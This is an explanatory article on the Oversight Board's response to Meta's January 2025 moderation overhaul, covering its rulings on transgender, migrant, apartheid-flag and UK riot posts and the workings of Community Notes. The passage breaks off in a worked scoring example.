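# The Oversight Board's Response to Meta's January 2025 Content Policy Overhaul

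## What Meta changed in January 2025 and what the Board can require

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns all three platforms, created the Board and pays for it through a trust. The Board has taken cases since 2020. Meta must comply with the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it may reject the Board's policy advice as long as it responds.

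On January 7, 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, relaxed its rules on hateful speech and cut back the software that searches for rule-breaking posts. The Board published its first rulings since the overhaul on April 23. It criticized how Meta had made the changes and asked the company to find out whom they might harm. Supporters considered the overhaul a late correction to a system that silenced too many people by mistake. Opponents expected more abuse of minorities, and many suspected Meta of seeking favor with Trump.

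### The January 7 announcement

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the changes in a video. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, published a post with the details and appeared on Fox News's *Fox & Friends* the same morning. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) contains the text of both the video and the interview. Zuckerberg argued that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that a system that wrongly censors even 1% of posts affects millions of people. He also called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" toward speech.

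Meta had run its third-party fact-checking program since 2016 and extended it to Instagram in 2019. The program drew on more than 90 organizations working in over 60 languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces broad changes to fact-checking, content moderation policies* (2025). These organizations chose posts and rated their accuracy. If they rated a post false, Meta labeled it and showed it to fewer people. Kaplan wrote that a program meant to inform had too often become "a tool to censor", and on Fox he blamed political bias in what the fact-checkers chose to check and how. American users would instead get Community Notes, modeled on a feature of X. Users write these corrections and rate one another's, and a note does not reduce a post's reach.

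The fact-checkers disputed the charge of censorship, telling the New York Times that they had no role in deciding what Meta did with the posts they checked, according to SPLC's *How Meta’s policy updates could encourage hate and threaten democracy*. They were right that Meta chose the penalty, and it could have kept the labels without reducing the posts' reach. The charge of bias is harder to settle. In NPR's *Meta Oversight Board co-chair responds to company's decision to end fact-checking* (2025), Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor and then a co-chair of the Board, said he saw "pretty overwhelming evidence" that fact-checkers had corrected the right more than the left. But he added that people disagree about the reason, since more of the misinformation may have come from the right, and that this is very difficult to measure.

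Meta also lifted restrictions on speech about immigration, gender identity and gender, arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. It rewrote its Hate Speech policy, which covers attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or sex, and renamed it the Hateful Conduct policy. CNN (2025) reported that the new policy allowed users, for example, to call gay or transgender people mentally ill.

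The enforcement changes drew less notice but affect far more posts. Meta's automated systems had scanned for violations of every rule. They would now look only for illegal material and violations Meta considers severe, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drug sales and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would wait until a user reported the post. Meta would also set a higher confidence threshold for automated removals and use a large language model for a second assessment in some cases. Meta had also been demoting posts, or showing them to fewer people, when its systems predicted that they might break a rule. Kaplan said Meta would end most of those demotions.

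As evidence, Kaplan said that in December 2024 Meta removed millions of pieces of content a day, less than 1% of what people posted, and that Meta thought one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. By these figures, mistaken removals made up less than 0.2% of all content, but still amounted to hundreds of thousands of posts a day. Without a matching figure for the harmful posts that Meta missed, nobody can tell from this estimate whether the old balance was wrong, or by how much the new one would overshoot. Zuckerberg called the change a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

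The rest of the video was more openly political. Zuckerberg said Meta would again recommend posts about politics, which it had stopped doing when users complained of stress. It would also move its content moderation teams from California to Texas, where he expected less concern about their bias, and work with Trump against foreign governments that he said were pushing American companies to censor more.

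At first, it was unclear where each change applied. Fact-checking ended only in the United States, while the new hate speech rules applied worldwide from the first day. Early accounts differ on enforcement. Brandstätter, Hersey and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta's new content policies may impress Trump, European regulators not so much*, listed lighter moderation and the return of political content as worldwide changes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, in *More Transparency and Less Spin*, thought that Meta was introducing everything except the hate speech rules in the United States first and would expand later. By April 2025, the Board was describing the changes as "being rolled out globally". The fact-checking change may also extend beyond the United States, since the German financial site FinanzNachrichten reports in *Meta* (2026) that Meta plans to test Community Notes in 16 South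 American countries.

### First reactions

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, welcomed nearly all of Meta's changes, which matched proposals it had published in May 2024. FIRE argued that people have to review what automated systems flag, because those systems will always produce false positives. It said a crowd of users with different views should be less prone to bias than a few professional checkers, and easier to trust. It also preferred users' notes because they answer speech with more speech instead of taking it away through removal or demotion. But FIRE said civil libertarians should be alarmed when a social media company promises to work with any government, including the American one, and that it would judge Meta by its performance. FIRE disclosed that Meta has donated to it.

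David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also praised the changes, but with the condition stated in the title of Inserra (2025), *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had complained for years about wrongful removals, changed its mind within two days. At first, EFF (2025) supported any move toward freer expression and transparency, whatever the political motive, and welcomed Meta's admission that its automated systems made errors. It wanted Meta to keep professional fact-checkers alongside Community Notes because they had been useful abroad, for example in refuting genocide denial. After reading the new Hateful Conduct policy, EFF wrote on January 9 that it had been "our mistake" to respond to what was essentially a marketing video. It still thought that less automation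 and more staff for appeals would be good in theory. But it objected that if the test was what people may say on television or in Congress, Meta had applied it very selectively, mostly to hostile speech about LGBTQ people, whose own posts Meta had a record of wrongly removing.

That selectiveness added to accusations that Meta was courting Trump. *Meta’s oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to relax hate speech* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that since the November election, Meta had also replaced Nick Clegg as head of global policy with Kaplan, a former aide to President George W. Bush, and added Dana White, a close friend of Trump, to its board of directors. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reported that Trump called the policy changes "excellent" and said they were "probably" a result of his threats against Zuckerberg and the company. Ten current and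 former employees told Platformer that they expected substantially more harmful speech. Ben Leiner, a lecturer at the University of Virginia, told The New Arab that Meta was both seeking favor and saving on moderation costs.

On Fox, Kaplan partly conceded the point about timing. He said that a new president who believed in free expression gave Meta the space to act, and that earlier political pressure had all been for more removals. He denied that the change would last only as long as Trump's term, and pointed to a speech on free expression that Zuckerberg had given at Georgetown University years before. Both accounts can be true, since a company may hold a view for years and act on it only when doing so becomes safe or profitable. Meta's motive doesn't affect whether one removal in ten was a mistake, but it does give outsiders a reason to ask for evidence before they trust the remedy.

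### Who sits on the Board and who pays for it

The Board had 21 members in April 2025 and 20 a year later. Members include Tawakkol Karman, a Yemeni journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize; András Sajó, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights; Alan Rusbridger, who edited the Guardian for twenty years; and John Samples, a vice president of the Cato Institute. They contract with the Board, not Meta. Meta cannot remove them and has had no part in choosing new members since April 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members*. Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years. In January 2025 the co-chairs were McConnell, the former Danish prime minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt, the law professor Evelyn Aswad and the Mexican lawyer Pamela San Martín. San Martín is still a co-chair, now with Paolo Carozza and Khaled Mansour, according to Carozza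 and San Martín's 2026 *Oversight Board Leadership Update*.

Meta funds the Board through a trust with its own trustees. The trust owns the company that employs the Board's staff. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* describes this arrangement. Meta promised $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the Board, as the Board explained in 2022. In 2024 Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three more years.

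This protects the Board from being punished for a particular ruling, but much less from Meta losing interest. In early April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing alternatives, including a split in which the Board would work for other platforms and find its own funding. In May, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* announced a further payment that secures the Board's operations through 2028, but nobody has announced funding for later years. Reuters put the payment at $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

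### What binds Meta and what does not

Users can appeal Meta's decisions to the Board, including decisions to leave someone else's post up, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board picks a small number, favoring those that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's rules. By early 2026 it had reviewed more than 200 cases.

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta because Meta promised to follow such rulings in the charter it wrote for the Board. No statute requires it to. *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), published when Meta was still called Facebook, committed the company to carry out content decisions promptly and treated policy recommendations separately. Lawfare notes an exception for rulings that Meta could not follow without breaking the law. Meta applies a binding ruling only to the post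 under review and, where feasible, to identical posts in a parallel context.

A recommendation can go much further, because it can ask Meta to rewrite a rule for everyone, but Meta decides whether to follow it. The company must reply publicly within 60 days, according to the most recent account (older descriptions say 30). *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says Meta had replied to 326 recommendations by December 2025, and MediaPost reports that it has carried out about 75% of the Board's recommendations. That is a good record for advice that nobody can enforce, though a simple count treats a small change in wording the same as a new policy.

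The Board can also write a policy advisory opinion, a non-binding study of a general question, but only when Meta asks for one. So it could not reverse the January changes, though it could interpret the new hate speech rules when a suitable appeal came in. Carozza told Engadget, in *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*, that fact-checking was harder for the Board to address because disputes about it do not arise through ordinary appeals.

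### Whether Meta consulted the Board

Meta gave the Board short notice of the fact-checking change and no notice of the new hate speech rules. Asked on NPR on January 10 whether the Board had discussed those rules, McConnell answered, "This actually came as a surprise to us." The Financial Times reported the same in February, citing people at the Board, according to a summary by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group hostile to the Board. Meta executives had apparently told Trump officials of the change in advance, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Daily Beast.

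In the Board's first public statement, on January 7, the four co-chairs welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking and mentioned no other change. Aswad, McConnell and colleagues (2025) then had to add an update at the top of the statement, *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, acknowledging that Meta had announced changes "beyond fact-checking". According to the Financial Times, many Board members did not share the co-chairs' welcome. City AM's *Meta oversight co-chair* reported that a day later Thorning-Schmidt said it was wrong to call the Board "on board" and saw "huge problems" in some of the proposals, though she also thought the American system was overcomplicated and ready for reform. McConnell, speaking only for himself, said the timing looked like "buckling to political pressure". But he defended some of what Meta had changed, saying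 that taking down one side of the American argument over single-sex spaces biased the debate.

Meta had not consulted its other advisers either. The outside civil rights experts it had convened for years wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "shocked and disappointed" (GLAAD, *Meta civil rights advisory group's grave concerns with content policy changes*, 2025).

Dozens of civil society groups urged the Board's members to resign in protest. Carozza replied that only users would lose if they did. The Board had four hate speech cases open on January 7 and delayed them to ask Meta a new round of questions about the changed rules.

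### The rulings of April 23, 2025

The Board published 11 cases together, all from user appeals, after receiving comments from more than 1,000 people and organizations. In the full decisions, it left four posts up and ordered Meta to remove five. The table is based on the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*.

| Case | Posts | Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
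| Videos about transgender people in bathrooms and sports, United States | 2 | Stay up | Majority |
| Images of South Africa's apartheid-era flag | 2 | Stay up | Majority |
| Anti-migrant posts, Poland and Germany | 2 | Come down | Majority |
| Posts supporting the UK riots of summer 2024 | 3 | Come down | Unanimous |
| Drag artist's video | 1 | Meta was wrong to remove it | Summary |
| Comment about people with Down syndrome | 1 | Meta was wrong to miss it | Summary |

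The two summary decisions are short rulings on plain enforcement errors, one a wrongful removal and the other a failure to remove. Meta took down the drag artist's video because it contained a slur, although the performer used the word about themselves, which the rules expressly allow. The Board noted that such removals can deprive people of income as well as limit their speech. In the other case, Meta's systems missed a comment that blatantly dehumanized people with disabilities. Kaplan's December estimate would include the wrongful removal but not the missed comment.

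The January changes did not affect the outcome of any of the 11 cases. The Board addressed the changes in its 17 recommendations, some of which also concern older rules and enforcement practices. Meta was free to decline any or all of the recommendations.

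## The rulings on gender identity, immigration and the apartheid flag

The Board was divided on three of its April 23 rulings, which concerned videos about transgender people, posts about immigrants and images of South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The January changes did not alter any of the three outcomes, but the cases were the Board's first chance to interpret the new Hateful Conduct policy, and they showed that members disagreed about how much hateful speech Meta should allow. A panel of five members decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the result. The published decisions include both sides' reasoning, but no names or vote counts.

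### How the Board tests a post

The Board first asks whether a post breaks Meta's own rules. Meta applies a new rule to everything on its platforms, including older posts. The posts in these cases were all from 2024, so the Board checked them against the rules from both before and after January 7, 2025.

It then asks what human rights law requires, and this answer can override the first one. Its main source is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects free expression. The treaty binds governments, not companies. The Board uses it because Meta has publicly committed to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for companies. Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must pass three tests:

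- **Legality:** the rule must be public, and clear enough for people to know what they may post.
- **Legitimate aim:** the rule must serve a purpose that the treaty recognizes, such as protecting the rights of others.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction must be capable of achieving that purpose, must be the least intrusive way to do so, and must be in proportion to what it protects.

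Article 20 of the same treaty requires a ban on advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. To decide whether a post meets this threshold, the Board uses six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on incitement: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the post, how widely it spread, and how likely and imminent the harm is. Meta has a responsibility to remove posts that meet the threshold. The Board's members disagreed most about hateful posts that fall short of it.

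### The bathroom and athletics videos

The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) covers two posts shared by a large account known for its hostility to transgender people. In a Facebook video with about 43,000 views, a woman confronts a transgender woman for using the women's bathroom at an American university. The caption calls her a "male student who thinks he's a girl". An Instagram video with about 140,000 views shows a transgender girl winning a state-level track championship while some spectators disapprove. The caption names the athlete, a minor, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Meta left both posts up.

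In January, Meta had changed several rules that might apply. It deleted a ban on "statements denying existence", which had covered claims that a protected characteristic, such as a gender identity, does not or should not exist. It still bans calls to exclude people because of their gender identity, but with more exceptions. The published policy used to allow such calls only for health and support groups, and it now also allows them for bathrooms, sports and certain schools. Meta also began to permit "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious discourse about "transgenderism and homosexuality". It also dropped a sentence acknowledging that hate speech may in some cases promote violence offline.

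All members agreed that neither post breaks the new Hateful Conduct policy, but they disagreed about the old one. The majority thought that a post denied the existence of transgender people only if it made a categorical claim, such as that nobody is transgender. Writing that one person "thinks" she is a girl might be rude, but it was not a claim of that kind. The majority also found no call for exclusion in either post. The woman with the camera asked "Do you think that's OK?" but did not tell the other woman to leave, and the athletics post did not call for the runner to be disqualified.

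The minority thought that both captions dismissed all transgender identities as delusions and were meant to keep transgender women and girls out of bathrooms, sports and society. It therefore thought the January changes mattered, because the old Hate Speech policy required Meta to remove both posts and the new one allowed it to keep them. The minority still wanted both posts removed, but had to rely on human rights law and, for the athletics post, on Meta's separate rules against bullying.

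The majority welcomed one effect of the changes: users can now read in the public policy that Meta allows calls for gender-based exclusion from sports and bathrooms, which makes the rules easier to follow. Meta had already instructed its reviewers, in unpublished guidance, to allow such calls for sports. It had allowed them for bathrooms only when an internal team handled the post. Now all reviewers can apply the bathroom exception and leave such posts up without consulting that team.

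#### Whether the videos incited harm

On human rights, the majority found that neither post was likely to cause imminent violence or discrimination. Neither post called on anyone to act, and the account, though influential, had no authority to instruct its followers. The majority added that human rights law does not forbid basing access to bathrooms or sports on biological sex, so arguing for such a policy cannot in itself be incitement. It also thought that removing offensive views pushes people to platforms where they meet only people who agree with them. If Meta was worried about intolerance, the majority said, it could stop recommending the posts or limit sharing.

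Some members of the majority thought Meta could choose to ban misgendering, as long as it published a clear rule and enforced it fairly. They voted to keep the posts up because human rights law does not require Meta to have such a rule.

The minority gave more weight to the context and the speaker. More than 20% of American hate crimes in 2023 had an anti-LGBTQIA+ motive, and the Board's research linked the account's creator to several instances of harassment and threats against LGBTQIA+ people. Both posts had drawn hundreds of hateful comments. The minority concluded that the posts contributed to an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence.

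Neither side's account of the risk is fully convincing. The minority called the risk imminent but also argued that Meta would be too late if it waited for actual imminence, which largely removes the imminence requirement. The majority relied on the absence of any call to action and did not discuss the creator's link to earlier threats, the best evidence in the case that followers might act without being asked.

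#### The dispute over the athlete

Meta did not revise its Bullying and Harassment policy in January. The policy bans "claims about gender identity" aimed at a particular person, which Meta understands to include misgendering. But when that person is a private adult, the ban applies only if they report the post themselves. Nine users reported the bathroom video, but the woman in it was not among them, so all Board members agreed that the ban did not apply. Meta confirmed that it would have found a violation if she had reported the video.

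A minor does not have to report the post, but loses this protection if Meta considers her a "voluntary public figure", meaning someone who is widely covered in the news and has engaged with her fame. Meta put the runner in this category. She had received significant news coverage, and in 2023 she had spoken to a school newspaper about her transition. Meta said the post would have broken the rule without that classification.

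The whole Board found that the school newspaper interview was not a sufficient reason, but the majority reached the same result as Meta for a different reason. The athlete had chosen to compete in a state championship, in front of a large crowd, after the media had covered her earlier performances. The majority thought that respecting an older teenager's autonomy meant accepting that she could expect critical comments about her sex.

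The minority replied that entering a race is different from seeking celebrity, especially when the coverage is about a child's gender identity, which she cannot control. It called Meta's reasoning "circular cruelty", because press attacks on a child become the reason to remove her protection from further attacks. A child in that position can only give up her sport or put up with harassment. The majority's decision is weakest here, because Meta's definition requires the athlete to have engaged with the attention, and she may well have only expected it.

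Meta also told the Board that it would have left both videos up as newsworthy even if they had broken its rules.

#### GLAAD's criticism and Meta's reply

GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy group, argued in *Meta Oversight Board Allows Anti-Trans Hate From Others* (2025) that the posts harassed two identifiable people and that LGBTQ people's humanity "is not a matter of 'public debate.'" It wanted Meta to protect everyone from targeted misgendering, regardless of how famous they are or who reports the post. GLAAD also cited a Washington Post report that Meta executives had told the Board to treat the ruling carefully, given the political debate over transgender rights. This suggests that Meta put pressure on the Board, but not that the pressure affected the ruling.

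GLAAD did agree with the Board's request to delete the word "transgenderism" from the Hateful Conduct policy. The Board objected that the word presents being transgender as an ideology, and proposed "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation" instead. The Board did not ask Meta to stop allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, so Meta could adopt the new wording and still allow everything it allows now. The Board separately asked Meta to assess how the January 2025 changes affect LGBTQIA+ people.

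In June 2025, Meta replied that it would consider new terminology, though a clear explanation of the rules might require words that some people find offensive, according to *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a case page that the company updated with its reply. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* (2025) presented this as a refusal, but Meta had left the question open. In March 2026, Meta listed the request as still "assessing feasibility". The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning* reported that the word was still in the policy that spring, so after most of a year the delay had much the same practical effect as a refusal.

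The Board also wanted to make it easier for targets of bullying to report it, particularly since Meta now relies more on user reports for less severe violations. It asked Meta to let users designate trusted accounts that can report for them. It also pointed out that when many people report the same post, Meta's systems combine the reports, and the target's can get lost. Meta promised to assess both problems but warned that reporting on someone else's behalf would be technically difficult and open to abuse. It added that if reports arrive at different times, several human reviews take place before its software starts dismissing new ones, which makes a reviewer more likely to see the target's report.

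### The Polish and German posts about immigrants

The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) concerns two Facebook posts from the weeks before the June 2024 European Parliament elections. One, a meme posted by the far-right Polish political alliance Confederation, had about 170,000 views. It shows Prime Minister Donald Tusk looking through a peephole while a Black man walks up behind him. The text calls the man a "murzyn", a Polish word for a Black person that many consider derogatory, and links him to the European Union's new migration pact. The other post, from a German page opposed to left-leaning groups, had about 9,000 views. It shows an apparently AI-generated image of a blonde woman holding up her hand, with text telling people to stop coming to Germany because it needs no more "gang rape specialists".

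Meta left both posts up. A majority of the Board ordered it to remove them, the Polish one for a racial slur and the German one for an accusation against immigrants as a group.

#### The Polish word

Meta had considered adding "murzyn" to its list of banned slurs in 2023 but decided against it because the word had historically been neutral and its resemblance to other words could lead to wrongful removals. The majority gave more weight to current usage. The Polish Language Council advised in 2020 that the word was pejorative and should not be used in public, and the main dictionaries now mark it as offensive. The word also once meant "slave". The majority acknowledged that Meta's rules would have allowed the meme without this word.

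The minority accepted that the word can offend, but wanted clearer evidence that it inherently creates the "atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" in Meta's definition of a slur. Meta replied in June 2025, in its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), that it had begun a formal review of the word. It also agreed to involve outside groups earlier in its annual check of the slur lists, the only one of the four recommendations in this case that it fully accepted.

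#### When a statement covers a whole group

The decision on the German post depended on how Meta protects immigrants. Meta divides hateful attacks into Tier 1, the more severe, and Tier 2. It protects people from both tiers of attack based on characteristics such as race or religion, but protects immigrants only from Tier 1. In January, Meta moved accusations of less serious crimes from Tier 1 to Tier 2, so it no longer protects immigrants from them. Accusing immigrants of violent or sexual crimes is still a Tier 1 attack.

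Meta applies its Tier 1 bans only if a post targets more than half of a group. If the wording leaves this unclear, Meta's unpublished guidance tells reviewers to leave the post up. The Board's majority wanted to reverse that presumption, so that Meta would remove the post unless it clearly referred to less than half of the group. The results for four sentences are as follows:

| Sentence | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 | With the Board's presumption |
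|---|---|---|---|
| "Most migrants are thieves" | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Most migrants are rapists" | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| "Some migrants are rapists" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Immigrants are gang rapists" | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The Board's main proposal for this policy affects only the last sentence. It would tighten an older rule and leave in place Meta's January change, which affects only the sentence about thieves. For that change, the Board asked Meta only to study and reduce the harm to immigrants.

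The majority read the German post as an attack on immigrants in general, because it contained no qualifier such as "some". The post included, in small print, the address of an article on the German Parliament's website titled "Non-German suspects in gang rapes". Meta and the minority took the address as a sign that the post was not about most immigrants, since the article discusses why immigrants may be overrepresented in the statistics. The majority replied that the post reproduced only the title, and that this made the generalization worse.

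The minority also objected that the new presumption would unduly burden users with explaining themselves. Meta gave almost the same reason when it rejected the proposal in June 2025, adding that ambiguous posts may belong to a more nuanced debate that mass enforcement would suppress. Meta even allows severe accusations against "lots of" a group.

In ordinary usage, "immigrants are gang rapists" is a statement about immigrants in general, and anyone who means only some of them can add a word. Adding it would be a small burden if users knew they needed to. The majority suggested that Meta prompt people to reconsider their wording before they post. Meta tried something similar in 2023, when it warned users that a post might break its rules, and they deleted the post more than 20% of the time. The German post is a harder case than the sentence in the table, because it says who should stay away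 without saying how many of them are criminals.

The same dispute returned under the revised policy in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), although the January changes had not altered the ban at issue. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a fake video of a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because the accusation concerned only some refugees. In September 2026, a majority of the Board ruled that the video targeted refugees as an entire group and ordered Meta to remove it, but the ruling does not change Meta's presumption. A minority thought the real target was the politician's supposed views.

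#### Harm that builds up

The majority argued that slurs and sweeping accusations do harm through repetition, by making discrimination more likely and driving minorities out of public debate. It did not claim that either of the 2024 posts would cause imminent violence. Meta has to act quickly and with incomplete information, while a government can investigate before it punishes someone. The majority also cited rising crime against migrants in Germany and vigilante "civic patrols" that target foreigners in Poland. This evidence shows that the climate was dangerous, but it does not show what the two posts added to it.

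The minority thought this idea of cumulative harm was "so elastic as to depart from requirements of basic causation". With enough repetition, almost any hostile opinion could qualify. The two sides also disagreed about the Polish meme, which a political party had published. The majority thought the party had the reach to influence its supporters, while the minority argued that voters should see what parties actually say before an election. MRC Free Speech America (2025) went further and described removals that the Board ordered in other cases that day as censorship.

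Carozza gave a stricter account of the Board's approach in the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* (2025). He said the Board would draw the line at speech that was a direct and likely cause of physical attacks. That standard fits the riot cases he was discussing and is close to the majority's reasoning on the transgender videos, but the majority on immigration required less.

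### The apartheid-era flag

The Oversight Board's *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025) deals with two Facebook posts from before South Africa's May 2024 election. One, with about 600,000 views, shows a white soldier with the old flag and asks people to share it if they "served under this flag". The other, with about two million views, combines the flag with scenes of segregated life, calls them the "good old days" and invites readers to "read between the lines". All members found that both posts broke Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, which prohibits even "unclear references" to white separatism. The majority still kept them up. It considered removal unnecessary because the posts called for no action, the speakers were not influential, and experts reported no interracial violence or calls for it from the white minority before the election. It also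 worried that the ban on unclear references was too broad, and encouraged Meta to examine how accurately it enforces the ban and whether such removals respect human rights. The minority considered the flag itself a statement of support for segregation and wanted both posts removed, partly because of the cumulative harm that had persuaded the majority in the immigration case. South African courts treat gratuitous display of the flag as hate speech. The Board asked Meta to name apartheid in its list of hateful ideologies, and in March 2026 Meta was still planning to study how people use the word on its platforms.

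## The UK riots ruling and the move from fact-checking to Community Notes

The Board's members agreed about the posts from the 2024 UK riots, which appeared while crowds were already attacking hotels that housed immigrants. The case led the Board to ask whether Community Notes could replace the work fact-checkers had done during the riots. Meta later sought the Board's advice on expanding Community Notes abroad, and in September 2026 it began testing them in Latin America.

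### Three posts from the riots

On July 29, 2024, Axel Rudakubana, a British 17-year-old, killed three girls and injured ten other people at a dance workshop in Southport. A false name for the attacker soon spread online, along with the claim that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. Users shared one such post more than six million times. The police disputed the rumors the next day, but anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim protests followed in 28 cities and towns, and many turned into riots. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) covers three Facebook posts from that period, each with roughly 1,000 views:

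- A text post of July 31 called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants," "terrorists" and "scum" live.
- An image from the same day, probably AI-generated, shows four Muslim men chasing a crying blond toddler past the Houses of Parliament. One holds a knife, and a plane flies toward Big Ben. The caption includes the words "Wake up".
- Another probably AI-generated image, posted on August 4, shows a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men. It gives a time and place for a protest in Newcastle, with the caption "Here we go again."

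Users reported all three posts. Meta's software found no violation, either then or when the users appealed. No person at Meta reviewed the posts until the Board selected the cases. Meta then removed the text post but defended its decision to keep both images.

Meta argued that the Newcastle image contained no threat and no clear target. The Board replied that, after days of attacks on Muslims and immigrants, the picture, caption and meeting place amounted to a clear call to continue the violence. Meta thought the toddler image referred only to the man or men falsely accused of the Southport attack, and its rules allow accusations against particular people. But the image shows four men rather than one, and a boy in London rather than three girls in Southport. The Board also found it strange to excuse hate speech by pointing to a false rumor spread partly by anti-Muslim prejudice.

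The case revealed a little-noticed change from January 2025. Meta's internal guidance now allows users to say that an entire religious or ethnic group "kill", because Meta treats this as a statement about behavior. Calling the same group "killers" still violates the policy. The Board found this distinction confusing, since either statement can dehumanize a whole group.

The members who disagreed about cumulative harm in the immigration case did not need to rely on that idea here, because the violence was already under way. The Board thought even an obscure user's post could go viral in such conditions and set off more unrest. This reasoning fits the text post and the Newcastle image better than the toddler image, which contained no call to go anywhere. The case for removing the toddler image depends more on Meta's ban on calling a religious group criminals.

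### The late emergency response

In 2022, after a Board recommendation, Meta introduced its Crisis Policy Protocol, a procedure for emergencies that raise the risk of imminent harm. Meta used the protocol for the riots but did not designate the UK a high-risk location until August 6, a week after the riots began and a day before they ended. All three posts were already up by then. During the two-week designation, Meta removed calls to bring weapons anywhere in the UK or to force entry into high-risk locations.

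The Board thought Meta should have acted in the first hours and days, when it could have searched for keywords and hashtags and assigned regional specialists to guide its reviewers. It asked Meta to set criteria that would activate the protocol immediately. But if Meta had only acted faster, it might have caught just the text post, because its experts still saw no violation in the two images months later. The Board therefore also asked for clearer rules on images and for in-house staff to guide other reviewers during a crisis.

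Meta added its reply to its page *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) in June 2025. It accepted only the request for in-house guidance, and only in part. It said a separate framework from summer 2024 already sent urgent material to specialist teams, and that it had used it during the Turkish protests of March 2025 and the India-Pakistan conflict that May. It was still "assessing feasibility" for the other four recommendations.

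### Fact-checkers and the false name

During the riots, fact-checkers rated as false "several pieces of content" that gave a false name for the attacker. Meta labeled those posts and said it reduced their visibility within hours after they appeared. The Board did not know what share of the false posts had been reviewed, and it repeated an older complaint that fact-checkers never get to much of the material in their queue.

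For comparison, the Board cited research on X by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and misinformation. Five accounts that spread false claims during the riots published 1,060 posts between July 29 and August 5, and only one of those posts had a Community Note. The count covers everything those accounts posted, including anything that needed no correction, and nobody has a matching figure for Facebook. Notes were very scarce on X during the riots, but these figures don't measure how much better fact-checkers did on Facebook.

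The Board asked Meta to continually compare the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes with those of fact-checks when false information endangers public safety, publish the results, and update the Board every six months. Meta replied that it would assess the program over time and consider which measures to use, but that notes "are not the same as third party fact checks". Users may add a note to give a tip or a useful fact, so a note does not mean that a post is false. This description is fair, but Meta could still measure how quickly each system corrects a false name.

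### How Community Notes selects notes

Meta began testing Community Notes in the United States on March 18, 2025, after about 200,000 people had signed up, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). The first notes appeared publicly about three weeks later, when the American fact-checking program ended.

Meta's *Community Notes* sets out the current rules. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account in good standing that is more than six months old. They write notes of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and other contributors rate each note "helpful" or "not helpful". A published note can disappear if later ratings go against it during its first two weeks, after which its status locks.

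Meta built its system on X's public code. The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics and uses only their past ratings. It places people who rate notes alike close together on a line, and people who usually disagree far apart. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic formula for X's version, which in words is:

*predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)*

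The last part accounts for approval that comes from shared views. The remaining approval is the note's helpfulness, and X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is high enough and it passes some further checks.

Suppose 100 people rate notes in a country with two parties. The algorithm places 80 Reds at one end of the line and 15 Blues at the other. The remaining five belong to a religious minority and side with each party about half the time, so the algorithm puts them in the middle. All raters are equally generous. A note's score is the approval that the formula predicts from someone in the exact middle, and a note needs 60% to appear.

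| Note | Reds who find it helpful | Blues | Minority | Total approval | Score | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Blue politician | 80 of 80 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 45% | No |
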